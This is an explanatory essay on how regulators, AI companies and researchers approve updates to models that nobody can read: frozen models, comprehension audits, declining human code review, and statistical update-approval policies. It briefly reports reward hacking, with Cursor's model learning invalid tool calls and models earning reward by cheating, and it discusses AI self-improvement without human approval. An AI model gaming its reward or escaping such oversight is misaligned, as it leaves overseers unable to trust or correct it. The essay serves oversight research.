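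Many banks buy models from suppliers that keep the code and training data secret. The guidance still calls for the bank to understand the product's design, data and performance, and to compare its outputs with real outcomes. The bank's validators then have to judge even ordinary software mostly by what it does, much as they would a neural network.

The guidance excludes generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (models that carry out tasks by taking actions). The regulators described them as "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to choose suitable controls. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that even the most mature discipline of risk management excludes these systems. The OCC announced plans to ask for information on how banks use them. For now, the 2026 guidance covers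 a credit model that a bank retrains once a year, but not an assistant whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months.

### The case for freezing

The argument for freezing begins with the fact that a test result applies only to the weights that were tested. Suppose a neural network inspects camera images of tablets on a production line, and in a test it catches all 3,000 cracked tablets. The manufacturer can then be 95% confident that the network misses fewer than one in 1,000 cracked tablets like those in the test. If the network goes on learning overnight, it will inspect tablets in the morning with different weights that nobody has tested.

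*Annex 22*, a draft on AI in medicine manufacturing from PIC/S, an international group of medicine inspectorates, went out for consultation in the European Union in July 2025. It would allow only *static* models, whose weights no longer change, in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models would also have to give the same output whenever they receive the same input. Under the draft, models that learn in use, generative AI and large language models "should not be used" for these tasks.

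The draft details what a person would sign for before such a model goes into use. An expert in the manufacturing process describes the model's task and the inputs it will meet, including rare ones, and sets the pass marks before the final test begins. The model must do at least as well as the process it replaces. The pass marks can differ between subgroups, such as types of defect, so that good results on common defects do not hide poor results on rare ones. Staff who have had access to the test data should not train the model. In an organisation too small to separate the roles, they may do so only alongside a colleague who has not seen the data.

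Reviewers must also check which input features led to the model's decisions. If a heat map shows that the network rejects tablets because of a mark on the conveyor belt, they have a reason to refuse the network despite its good score. When the network's confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having it label the tablet "undecided" instead of accepting or rejecting it.

Defenders of freezing can point to other advantages. A manufacturer can check at any time that the installed file is identical to the one it tested, and the draft requires measures to detect unauthorised changes. Investigators can rerun the same model on the same images after a bad batch. Every site with the same file has the same model, which prevents the variation between copies that Hatherley describes. Operators have time to learn when the model tends to go wrong, and that knowledge stays useful.

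None of this requires anyone to read the weights. A frozen model does not change until it is replaced, so there is no update opacity in the meantime. The model can still be impossible to explain, but its approver has to judge only one version.

The position has drawn strong opposition. Meeting notes from the European Medicines Agency, EMA (2026), record about 1,300 comments on the draft. Many respondents want rules based on the risk of each use instead of a ban on particular technologies, according to the specialist publisher GMP Publishing. Its news item *Annex 22* reports that the agency scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 as part of reassessing the exclusion. The draft was still not in force in August, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026). Scilife, which sells software to the industry, reports that the agency's inspectors aim to send the Commission a final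 text in the last quarter of 2026. The ban on learning in use is therefore still a proposal and may be softened.

Aviation regulators have also been cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024 that covers models trained before approval and leaves out learning in operation. This approach is particularly appealing in aviation because authorities certify a type of aircraft and then expect each aircraft to match it. If every aircraft learned from its own flights, the fleet would gradually drift from the certified design.

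*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the 2026 amendment to the AI Act requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules for AI safety components. Those requirements do not forbid learning in service, but makers of systems that keep learning must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Any ban on learning in flight will therefore have to come from aviation's own rules.

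An AI agent that saves notes and consults them later can change its behaviour even when its weights are frozen. A company therefore has to control the agent's stored instructions and memory as well, or accept that the system it tested will change in use.

### When conditions shift

Freezing a model does not prevent *dataset shift*, in which the data it receives in service no longer resemble the data its makers used to train and test it. The tablet inspector may have passed its test under new lamps. As the lamps dim, hairline cracks become harder to see, and the network may begin to miss them even though its weights have not changed.

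FinRegLab warns in its framework that credit models can deteriorate rapidly during a pandemic, after other broad economic shifts, or when an individual borrower loses a job. In the spring of 2020, for example, an American law required lenders that granted payment holidays to keep reporting many of those borrowers as up to date. Models trained on data from earlier years treated a clean record as a sign that someone was paying their debts, but it could now also belong to someone who had lost their income and had permission not to pay.

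Annex 22 would require manufacturers to monitor the model's performance and its inputs for drift. Monitoring the inputs works well for the dimming lamps, because the images get visibly darker. It works less well for the payment holidays, because each credit record could look normal while its meaning had changed. The bank would discover the problem from defaults, which can take months or years to appear.

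A company can sometimes handle a shift without retraining its model. Suppose a lender accepts a default risk of up to 4%, which in normal times means a credit score of at least 680. In a recession, the risk doubles at every score. The lender now needs applicants whose risk would normally be 2%, which in this example means a score of at least 720. FinRegLab notes that credit scores rank applicants by relative risk, even though the actual chance of default varies with the economy. If the ranking still holds, the lender can raise the cut-off to 720 and leave the model's weights unchanged. An approver can read that change and state its whole effect, which is that applicants scoring from 680 to 719 will no longer qualify.

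This does not help when the ranking itself is no longer accurate, as may have happened with the payment holidays. The bank would then have to retrain the model, replace it or rely on human judgement for a time.

Learning in service does not reliably solve the problem, which weakens the case against freezing. A credit model that learned continuously through 2020 would have learned from the misleading records too, and might have been wrong again when the payment holidays ended. Continuous learning can also pick up flaws in the training signal, as Cursor's engineers found when their model learned to make invalid tool calls. Which approach is better depends on how fast conditions change and how quickly the correct answers arrive. Developers of a programming assistant get reactions from users within minutes and can try out a new version at little risk. A bank waits much longer to learn whether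 a loan was sound, and a chemical plant cannot safely let a controller learn from its most serious mistakes.

### Replacing a frozen model

Someone eventually replaces a frozen model because its performance has fallen or a better one is available, and the approver again has to judge a change they cannot read. Freezing makes such approvals rarer. At the pace Cursor reported in early 2026, a company would release more than 1,500 versions a year, while a manufacturer that freezes its model might approve one.

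A single approval each year leaves time to examine the new model properly. The manufacturer can run it alongside the old one for several weeks, with only the old one making decisions, and have experts look at the tablets on which the two disagree. Nobody could do this for a model that changes every five hours. But the yearly replacement may differ more from its predecessor, since it can combine a year of new data, a different design and several repairs. If something goes wrong, it is harder to tell which of these caused it.

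A new model can pass the same test as the old one and still behave differently. Suppose each version catches 990 of 1,000 defective tablets, but the old one misses ten with hairline cracks and the new one misses ten with broken edges. Operators who have learned to watch for hairline cracks will now be watching for the wrong fault. A separate pass mark for each type of defect would reveal the difference, if someone had thought to separate those two types.

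A frozen model can also need a new approval when nobody has changed it. Under the draft Annex 22, manufacturers would have to assess any change to the model, the surrounding system or the manufacturing process, including changes to the objects the model inspects, and decide whether to test the model again. A new tablet coating could therefore require a retest even though the model's weights are the same. A manufacturer that decided against a retest would have to fully justify that decision. The person who signs the justification needs to know how the coating might affect the images, which requires expertise in tablets and cameras more than in neural networks.

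Freezing also keeps known faults in service for longer. If the tablet inspector is found to miss a rare defect, the manufacturer has to train a replacement, test it and get it approved before it can fix the fault. In the meantime, it can add a manual check or stop the line. A regulator can shorten the wait by approving certain kinds of change in advance, as some medical device regulators do, but it must then decide how much testing will be enough for a version that does not yet exist.

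## The case that an approver must understand the change

Even when a model is frozen and its replacement is tested, someone still has to approve weights that nobody can interpret. Some researchers argue that this approval is worthless unless the approver understands the change, because someone who could not have recognised a reason to reject an update would have approved any update.

Suppose one update in 20 is harmful. If an approver accepts every update, one approved update in 20 is harmful, the same as with no approver. If the approver understands enough to refuse half of the harmful updates, and accepts all the good ones, the share falls to one in 39. This argument applies only to approval meant to catch harmful updates, not to approval meant to slow releases down.

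The best-known demand for human approval of AI improvement comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between AI scientists. The Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao attended the Beijing meeting in March 2024, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance". The statement does not define approval, so clicking "accept" without reading anything could arguably count.

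Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do, although Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act does not make clear how deep this understanding must be. The article also concerns oversight of a system in use. A hospital's overseers might understand the current version of a diagnostic tool well enough without knowing how it differs from the previous one.

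In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues drew the strictest conclusion, arguing that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless and that companies can honour the Beijing statement only if their staff still understand what AI produces for them.

### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to say how much understanding is enough. They define a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the least that a person in a given role must understand for their oversight to be meaningful. The person must be able to:

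- find errors in an output that looks plausible
- rebuild the reasoning behind a task under time pressure, without an automated summary
- recognise when the work should stop and go to someone else

Strength in one ability cannot make up for the lack of another. A person below the threshold can still sign forms but has no real control, a condition Lin and colleagues call "empty oversight". They expect the decline to stay hidden for a long time, because AI assistance compensates for the missing knowledge until something unusual happens. They therefore recommend regular checks without AI help, such as planting a bug in a program and asking the responsible engineer to diagnose it.

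The plant engineer with the retrained reactor network could pass a check like this by spotting a feed rate that the cooling cannot handle. But the check would test knowledge of the reactor, which the engineer could have without knowing what the retraining changed.

A homeowner would fail any such check for a smart lock. When people in a role cannot reach the threshold, Lin and colleagues recommend redesigning the work, narrowing their role or moving the responsibility to someone who can reach it. By this standard, the lock's maker should not assume that a homeowner who taps "install" accepts responsibility for what the lock does next.

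The proposal is an argument based on other people's research. Lin and colleagues do not measure the threshold for any job, or show that oversight collapses suddenly instead of declining gradually.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, suggests a test that is easier to apply. Every important choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it, stated so that a third party can check it. A manufacturer replacing its tablet inspector might record: "We chose the new version because it missed four of 1,000 broken edges. Had it missed more than ten, we would have kept the old one." Someone who approves everything has no such condition to record. An approver can write this record, and an outsider can check it against the test results, without reading the model's weights.

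The record covers only the reasons that someone thought of. Lumbroso also describes having AI systems build a mobile app in a programming language that Lumbroso never needed to read. Lumbroso could check whether the app worked, but only someone else could verify the reasons for the technical choices. A hospital that receives a well-documented update from its supplier is in the same position.

### What AI companies hand over to AI

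Inside AI companies, the approvers are experts, and much of what they approve is ordinary code that they could read. Some of that code affects updates by preparing the data, running the training and selecting the version that goes out to customers.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Bodkin and colleagues cite executives' statements that AI writes 80% of the code at OpenAI and 75% of new code at Google, where engineers approve it.

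Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development by August 2026. On the scale Anthropic used, "leads" means the AI completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. This arrangement fits the Beijing statement's wording because it includes human approval and some human assistance. But Bodkin and colleagues observe that the definition does not require the person to understand the output.

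AI agents also produce far more output than people can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that agents' interactive working hours outnumbered employees' hours six to one by August. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an outside assessment described in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

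Some employees say they have largely stopped reading the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher known as roon wrote that people were still reading the code about one generation of models earlier, but that staff now have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the model to read what the first produced. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These individual remarks do not establish how common the experience is.

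Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read each proposed change before it can merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers had let through and that caused past incidents on claude.ai. This is a serious argument against requiring human understanding, since a reviewer that finds more bugs may protect users better than one who understands more. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate on its own. The same analysis supports them, because the reviewer would have missed the other two-thirds of the bugs.

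### Human review in open-source projects

Companies rarely publish how closely their staff review code, so Bodkin and colleagues studied pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from 2,135 public GitHub repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months to June 2026. For each merged change, they recorded whether a person other than the author had reviewed it within eight weeks, and how many comments people had left on particular lines.

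Between the two periods, the median regular contributor's code output rose 183%. People kept reviewing about the same share of changes without detectable AI use, but they left less than half as many comments per thousand lines. The last two columns below come from dividing the study's totals.

| Merged changes | Reviewed by a person | Comments per 1,000 lines | Lines per reviewed change | Comments per reviewed change |
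|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected, early 2024 | 77% | 3.96 | 366 | 1.45 |
| No AI detected, June 2026 | 79% | 1.82 | 603 | 1.10 |
| AI detected, June 2026 | 71% | 1.44 | 772 | 1.11 |

Most of the fall in comments per line comes from changes getting longer. In June 2026, reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments per change they opened than in early 2024, but had to cover far more code. They commented about as often on changes with detected AI use as on changes without it. The lower review rate for AI-assisted changes disappears when the researchers give more weight to projects with more active contributors.

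Review was much less common for 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, usually with automation. People reviewed about half of the merged changes from these accounts in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. But in repositories active throughout the study, people reviewed 44% in June 2026, so much of the decline comes from newer or less active projects.

The figures don't measure how much anyone understood. A reviewer may read carefully without commenting, or may let an automated reviewer handle small corrections. The line counts include software-generated files that nobody would normally read. By the end, the researchers could detect AI use in only 17% of changes. That figure is a minimum, so the "no AI" group certainly contains some AI-written code. Frontier companies may also review their code quite differently from public projects. The study is good evidence that human commentary has not kept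 pace with the volume of code, but much weaker evidence that understanding has declined.

### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test understanding directly, with what they call comprehension audits. Auditors, preferably from outside the company, would spend an extended period inside it with access to its code, documents and plans. An audit would proceed as follows:

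1. **Choosing the work.** The auditors pick a *contribution*, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. They pick some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team whose output has tripled while its review comments have dwindled.
2. **Preparing.** The auditors study the code, results and decision records without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram.
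3. **Questioning.** For up to about 90 minutes, the people responsible explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or produce answers. They must say if they learned something only after finishing the work.
4. **Grading.** The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one person must be able to answer for each important aspect, but no single person needs to know everything. One critical gap is enough for a failure.
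5. **Pausing.** After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution, and the company pauses the release of every system that depends on it, including for internal use. The pause lasts until the team has fixed the problem and the auditors have verified it. An appeal does not lift it.
6. **Escalating.** After repeated failures or one that affects a critical system, the unit loses its authority to release anything. The company must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards.

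Employees would face no discipline for a failed audit. This is meant to keep them honest and to avoid making scapegoats of them.

The ban on AI-generated answers has some experimental support. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people studied pieces of code with or without an AI assistant and then took a quiz. Complete comprehension was slightly less common with the assistant (50% against 58%), and the planned analysis found no effect on the accuracy of their answers. The assistant also increased mental load, as measured by reaction times, but participants did not notice. An engineer who has just asked an AI to explain a change may therefore feel better informed than they are. The experiment did not test anything as large as a training system, where an assistant might help more.

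Auditors examine only a sample, so most updates would go out without an audit. If a share *f* of contributions would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 17 audits, that chance is 99% if a quarter of contributions would fail, but 58% if only one in 20 would. Reaching 99% in the second case takes 90 audits. The audits are therefore much better suited to detecting a widespread loss of understanding than to stopping one badly understood update.

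The proposal gives an invented example of what an audit could catch. A team has built software that trains many versions of a model, scores them and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team leader tells the auditors that the software excludes training runs that stop early. A colleague finds in the code that it instead fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so the software could pass on an unfinished model. Nobody knows whether that has happened. The team fails the audit, even though people had reviewed every change and all the automatic checks had passed.

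### What the audit leaves out

Bodkin and colleagues divide the required understanding into three levels. Contributors need a deep understanding of the design, the code and the process they followed. They need good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results. The industry generally knows little about the inside of the model and the root causes of its behaviour, and contributors need to know no more than that.

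Retrained models pose a serious difficulty for the view that an approver must understand the change. In the invented case, the fault was in ordinary code, where a person could find it by reading. When a company retrains a model, the change that reaches customers is the new weights. The audit tests whether people understand how they made that change, but it does not require anyone to explain the weights or what the model learned.

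Cursor's engineers would probably have passed such an audit while their coding model was learning to make invalid tool calls. They knew how training treated those calls but did not foresee what the model would learn from it.

A second invented case shows that the audit can also pass weak evidence. An engineer preparing a report on a release candidate sees a score on one test swing by six points. The engineer suspects three causes, runs the test again under different conditions, gets a normal result and reports only that. The engineer cannot say which cause was responsible or justify leaving out the first result. The team still passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the auditors grade understanding and the engineer understands what happened. Bodkin and colleagues deliberately separate understanding from rigor so that people have less reason to hide mistakes. But a company could then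 release an update based on a test result that nobody has shown to be valid.

Nobody can yet explain a large model's behaviour in full, although researchers are developing methods for reading parts of a model's internals. Supporters of the requirement reply that nobody can reasonably demand more than an understanding of the designs, code and methods. Researchers have always had to know these, and they can still know them when AI does the work. A rule that required a full explanation of the model's behaviour would block every update, including one that repaired a dangerous fault.

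The reply is partly persuasive. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues that whether someone's understanding is adequate depends on who they are, what they need to understand and why. Knowledge of the process is very useful for deciding whether to trust the evidence behind an update. Someone who has it can notice that the test questions were also in the training data, that the model could earn its reward by cheating, or that nobody tested the smallest group of patients. Each of these is a good reason to refuse an update. Such knowledge also helps after something goes wrong. Cursor's engineers could correct the reward because they knew how it worked.

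But accepting this reply means giving up part of the original claim. Suppose a team does everything properly, and the retrained model still gives worse advice to patients with a rare combination of illnesses that no test included. An approver who understands the whole process is no more likely to recognise that fault than one who understands none of it. On the principle that uninformed approval adds nothing, this approval adds no protection against faults of this kind.

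The view is therefore defensible only in a narrower form. An approver should understand how the maker produced the update and its test results well enough to recognise when they are unreliable. Many current approvers would fail this standard. It also makes the value of approval depend heavily on how much the tests can reveal.

The comparison with other professions has similar limits. Regulators already test nuclear reactor operators' knowledge, and the law requires qualified people to certify batches of medicine. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that these people work with systems whose principles are well understood. A reactor operator can use physics to predict what will happen if a pump stops, but a researcher who knows exactly how a model was trained often cannot predict its answer to a new question.

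### Whether anyone has tried it

No company had tried a comprehension audit when Bodkin and colleagues published their proposal. They suggest a three-month pilot at a leading AI company, with two full-time external auditors and at least 22 audits. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, excluding setting up access. The company would not have to pause anything if it failed an audit during the pilot.

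The pilot could show whether different auditors give the same grades and how much the audits cost. It would be harder to tell whether the audits work, because good grades could mean either that the staff understand their work or that the questions are too easy. Auditors could partly resolve this by also questioning engineers who had not worked on the project. If those engineers passed too, the questions would be too easy.

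Companies have begun to let outsiders in for purposes other than testing what staff understand. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither commitment includes testing staff understanding.

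Even when outside evaluators have access, the public may not be able to check their findings. METR, an evaluation organisation, reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Reports on comprehension audits would contain the same kind of information, so a company might publish its grades but withhold the graded answers.

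## The case that tested behaviour is enough

According to a rival view, an approver needs to know how well the new version performs on enough relevant cases, but does not need to understand why.

Regulators already approve drugs on the basis of tested behaviour. Nobody fully understands how lithium works, but doctors have prescribed it for bipolar disorder for decades because trials showed its benefits and side effects. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) applies the same reasoning to medical software. Its approval rules use only measured performance, so they treat a simple formula and a neural network alike. A hospital that cannot say why version 8 differs from version 7 can still run both on the same 5,000 scans and count the errors.

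The comparison with drugs is limited because every tablet sold contains the same compound as the tablets in the trial, whereas each retraining produces something closer to a new compound, and a software maker can retrain in hours. Feng and colleagues also point out that drug makers have sometimes changed a product for commercial reasons, such as extending a patent or making it harder for competitors to compare their products with it. Regulators therefore ask for further studies when a drug changes. The analogy supports testing every update, which is more demanding than testing a product once.

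### Trust in a reliable process

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek gave the view a philosophical form in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They were writing about computer simulations, which carry out far more steps than any person could follow. Under their *computational reliabilism*, a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The scientist does not have to retrace the calculation. Evidence of reliability can come from several places:

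- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and matches observations
- tests of whether the results survive small changes in the assumptions
- the record of earlier successes and failures
- the judgement of experts in the field

The track record is the hardest of these to apply to an updated model. A diagnostic system may have diagnosed patients accurately for five years, but the retrained version made none of those diagnoses. It has the same maker and usually the same design, which is some evidence that it will also do well. Beyond that, the old record applies only to the extent that the two versions behave alike, which the approver has to test.

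Hatherley objects that reliability varies with the population and the level of analysis. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have a rare combination of illnesses. The old version of a diagnostic system is right for 90% of patients, both with and without the combination. The new version is right for 92% of patients without it and 80% of patients with it. Overall accuracy rises to 90.8%, so the system is more reliable for the hospital as a whole but less reliable for the 1,000 patients with the combination. At a clinic where half the patients have the combination, the same update lowers overall accuracy from 90% to 86%. A doctor treating a patient with the combination needs the accuracy figure for that group, but may not know that it has to be calculated separately.

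A defender can answer that testers should measure each group separately. This is a good answer, and Feng and colleagues allow for it, but it takes a lot of data. Suppose the old and new versions disagree on one in ten patients who have the disease. A tester wants only a 5% chance of passing an update that is five percentage points worse at detecting the disease, and an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good. The tester then needs about 250 patients with the disease. If the group makes up 2% of such patients, the tester has to collect about 12,500 of them to find 250 in the group.

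Adding groups also makes it harder for good updates to pass. If an equally good update has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it will pass all ten tests only about one time in nine. An approver who checks ten groups must therefore collect more data for each or refuse many harmless updates.

### What counts as an acceptable update

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting makers of medical software change their products under rules agreed in advance, but it did not specify what those rules should be. Feng and colleagues set out to fill this gap. They define an update as acceptable if the new version is *non-inferior* on every measure and *superior* on at least one. Non-inferior means no worse than the old version by more than a fixed margin, and superior means better by any amount. If *m* is a measure on which higher is better, and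 ε is the margin for that measure, then:

- *m*(new) ≥ *m*(old) − ε for every measure
- *m*(new) > *m*(old) for at least one measure

Their main examples use two measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with a condition whom the software flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the software does not flag. They discuss ContaCT, which looks for blocked large arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. In the maker's study, its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity was 89%.

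Suppose an update changes these to 83% and 93%, and the margin is five points. The update is acceptable because sensitivity falls by less than the margin and specificity rises. Among 10,000 scans, of which 1,000 show a blockage, the new version would miss 40 more blockages and raise 360 fewer false alarms.

The reverse change would also be acceptable, since specificity would fall by four points while sensitivity rose. A maker could alternate between the two versions indefinitely and each switch would count as an acceptable update, so passing this test does not mean that the product has improved.

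The definition also requires a choice of which old version to compare with. Feng and colleagues compare six policies:

- **Fixed:** keep the first model and approve no updates.
- **Blind:** approve every update.
- **Baseline:** approve an update that is acceptable compared with the first model.
- **Reset:** approve an update that is acceptable compared with the model now in use.
- **BAC:** approve an update only if it is acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and limit the expected number of mistakes.
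- **BABR:** make the same comparisons as BAC, but allow more room for mistakes after clear improvements.

The last two are named after the errors they control. A *bad approval* is the approval of a version that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. The *bad approval count*, or BAC, is the expected number of bad approvals within a recent period. Bad approvals happen because a worse model can look good by chance when it is tested on a limited number of patients. At the usual 5% level, an update that should fail has up to a 5% chance of passing. If a maker submits 20 such updates and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is as high as 64%.

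The BAC policy handles this by treating the chance of error as a budget. In the simulations, it limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 steps. If the maker proposes a version at every step and the policy divides the budget evenly, each test runs at a level of about 1.3% instead of 5%. A test's share returns to the budget once the test falls outside the window. With an unlimited window, no share would ever return, and the policy would eventually have almost no budget left for approvals.

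BABR divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new *benchmarks*. A benchmark is a version shown to be at least as good as the previous benchmark on every measure and better on one. A maker that keeps producing real improvements can therefore get updates approved faster. Counting benchmarks instead of approvals stops the maker from lowering its BABR by switching back and forth between two versions.

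### Gradual deterioration

Small permitted losses can add up under the Reset policy, which approves a new model if it is an acceptable replacement for the one people are using. Researchers first described this problem, which they named *bio-creep*, in drug trials where each new drug only has to be about as good as the last.

Suppose the margin is 0.05, or five percentage points. Each update loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, and the two measures take turns. Assume also that the tests are perfectly accurate, so that chance plays no part. If both measures start at 80%, they change as follows:

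| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 80% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 77.5% | 81.25% | Passes | Passes |
| Update 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% | Passes | Fails, because both measures are lower |
| Update 3 | 76.25% | 80% | Passes | Fails, because neither measure is higher |
| Update 4 | 77.5% | 77.5% | Passes | Fails, because both measures are lower |
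| Update 20 | 67.5% | 67.5% | Passes | Fails, because both measures are lower |

Each pair of updates lowers both measures by 1.25 points, so 20 updates lower them by 12.5 points. The software then misses 125 more of every 1,000 people with the condition than it did at the start, even though every approval followed the rule.

A policy that compares each update with all earlier approved versions would rule out the second update. It would still allow some loss, because after update 1 the maker could make the same trade again and reach 75% and 82.5%, which is just within the margin. But it would rule out a third trade in that direction, because no measure may fall more than five points below its highest level in any approved version.

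A maker could submit a series of worsening models without meaning harm. Feng and colleagues mention makers who try to use fewer inputs so that a product is cheaper or simpler, and models that fit their training data too closely. A biological marker may also lose its predictive value over time.

In the simulations, tests used limited samples, so even the Reset policy refused many updates. The table below gives averages over 50 runs. In the first setting, the proposed models gradually deteriorated over 200 steps. In the second, which lasted 100 steps, they improved for 15 steps and then alternated between worsening and improving every ten steps. Specificity was almost the same as sensitivity throughout.

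| Policy | Deteriorating models: updates approved | Final sensitivity | Fluctuating models: updates approved | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Blind | Not reported | Not reported | 98.0 | 71.1% |
| Baseline | 1.2 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% |
| Reset | 8.9 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% |
| BAC | 1.0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% |
| BABR | 0.9 | 77.7% | 1.9 | 79.9% |

Baseline did well when the models were deteriorating, because the first model was the best one. It did badly once the models had improved, because it still accepted any update that compared well with the weak first version. Reset did badly on the deteriorating models and well on the improving ones. BAC and BABR did well in both settings, which is the main argument for comparing an update with all the models that came before it.

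This caution also delays good updates. In another simulation, the maker retrained a model on a steadily growing set of patients, so most updates were real improvements. All the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of at least 95%. Averaged over the whole run, however, sensitivity was 82.5% under BAC and 92.2% under Blind, because patients waited longer for the better versions under BAC. Under Fixed, it stayed at 57.4%. Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies prevent creep without greatly reducing the ability to approve good updates. That is fair for the models' final sensitivity, but it understates how much the delay could harm patients in the meantime.

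### When the population changes

These guarantees assume that the patients who provide the test data resemble the patients who will use the new version. They still roughly hold when the population changes, as long as the same model remains better, but they fail if which model is better keeps changing. In a simulation of that case, BAC approved models that looked better when tested but were worse on average. Average sensitivity over the run was about 69%, compared with 71% for keeping the first model.

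The correct answers can also arrive too late. Feng and colleagues discuss a blood test for cancer whose accuracy is measured by who is diagnosed within the next 30 months. If the maker retrained the test monthly, it could have 30 newer versions by the time it had full results for the first. The test can also influence the diagnoses used to judge it, because a patient with a worrying score is likely to get more examinations and so has a greater chance of being diagnosed.

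Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, suggests letting the approval policy learn from experience how cautious to be. The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving every update immediately to approving none. One strategy always *abstains*, meaning the software makes no prediction and a doctor handles the case or orders more tests. Abstaining carries a fixed penalty, chosen in advance on the same scale as the penalty for a wrong prediction.

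All strategies start with equal weight. After each period, the method multiplies each strategy's weight by e<sup>−λL</sup>, where *L* is the strategy's average loss in that period and λ sets how fast the weights change. It then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose λ is 1.6 (roughly the average in Feng's simulations), one strategy's loss is 0.3 per period, and the loss from abstaining is 0.1. After ten periods, that strategy's weight is about 4% of abstaining's weight. If every model the maker proposes is poor, most of the weight moves to abstaining, and more cases go to doctors.

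The option to abstain makes it possible to limit the average loss to the loss from abstaining plus a margin. In the simulations that margin was 60% of the loss from abstaining, so the guaranteed limit was 1.6 times the loss from never using the software. Actual losses were usually lower. The guarantee also assumes a known limit on how much any model's performance can worsen from one period to the next, and a sudden epidemic could make it worsen by more than that.

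Feng tried the method on ten years of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, using a model that predicted which patients would die in hospital. The average loss of a model left unchanged rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Retraining every three months and approving every version gave a loss of 0.075, and the learning method gave about 0.08. It had gradually given more weight to approving everything, because updates to this model kept working. The result shows that caution is not always better, but it is weak evidence about sudden changes, because the hospital had shifted the dates in the records to protect privacy, which smoothed out some of the drift.

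Abstaining works only if somebody can take over the case. A hospital can send an uncertain scan to a radiologist if it still has enough radiologists. A lane-keeping system that abstains at 120 km/h passes the decision to a driver who may not be paying attention. The method also needs a correct answer for every case it learns from, and it tracks only one measure of performance.

### Error control over a system's lifetime

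The BAC policy limits mistakes within a window, so they can still build up over many years. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, aim to limit the chance that a harmful update ever gets through. They study AI agents that analyse data and reach a yes-or-no conclusion, such as whether a generic drug delivers the same dose as the original. Their target is a false yes in at most 5% of the cases where the true answer is no. In earlier research they cite, an update that replaced such an agent's language model raised this rate from 8.2% to 78% on one benchmark.

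Their method, *continual validation*, works as follows:

1. The developer, who may be a person or an AI model, proposes an update and freezes it.
2. The validator simulates new datasets in which the correct answer is no, under a range of conditions such as different numbers of patients.
3. It runs the frozen version on these datasets and counts the false yeses.
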